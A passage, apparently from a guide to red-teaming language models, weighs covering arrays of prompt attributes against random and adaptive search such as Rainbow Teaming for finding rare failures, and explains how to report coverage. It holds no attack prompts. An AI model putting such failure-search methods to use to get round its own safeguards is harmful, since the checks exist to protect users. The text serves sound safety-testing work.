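An array is therefore a good way to look for a failure that occurs often but only with an unusual pair of values, especially if constraints make that pair hard to reach at random. It doesn't help much with a pair that fails only 1% of the time. Checking all 100 pairings of category and style for such a failure, with a 95% chance of seeing it, takes 29,900 prompts, and a random plan needs about as many. The team would do better to concentrate on a few serious combinations, or to use a search like Rainbow Teaming's to find wordings that fail more often.

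Covering arrays are most useful for documenting what the team tried. The team can state that every allowed pair of attribute values appeared in at least one prompt, list the number of prompts for each pair, and report the failures. An adaptive run can produce the same kind of table if the team labels its prompts afterwards, but categories the team dropped early will have few tests, so few failures there would be weak evidence that the model handles them safely.

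The team can combine these methods by running a covering array first and choosing the remaining tests adaptively, as long as it reports the two sets of results separately.
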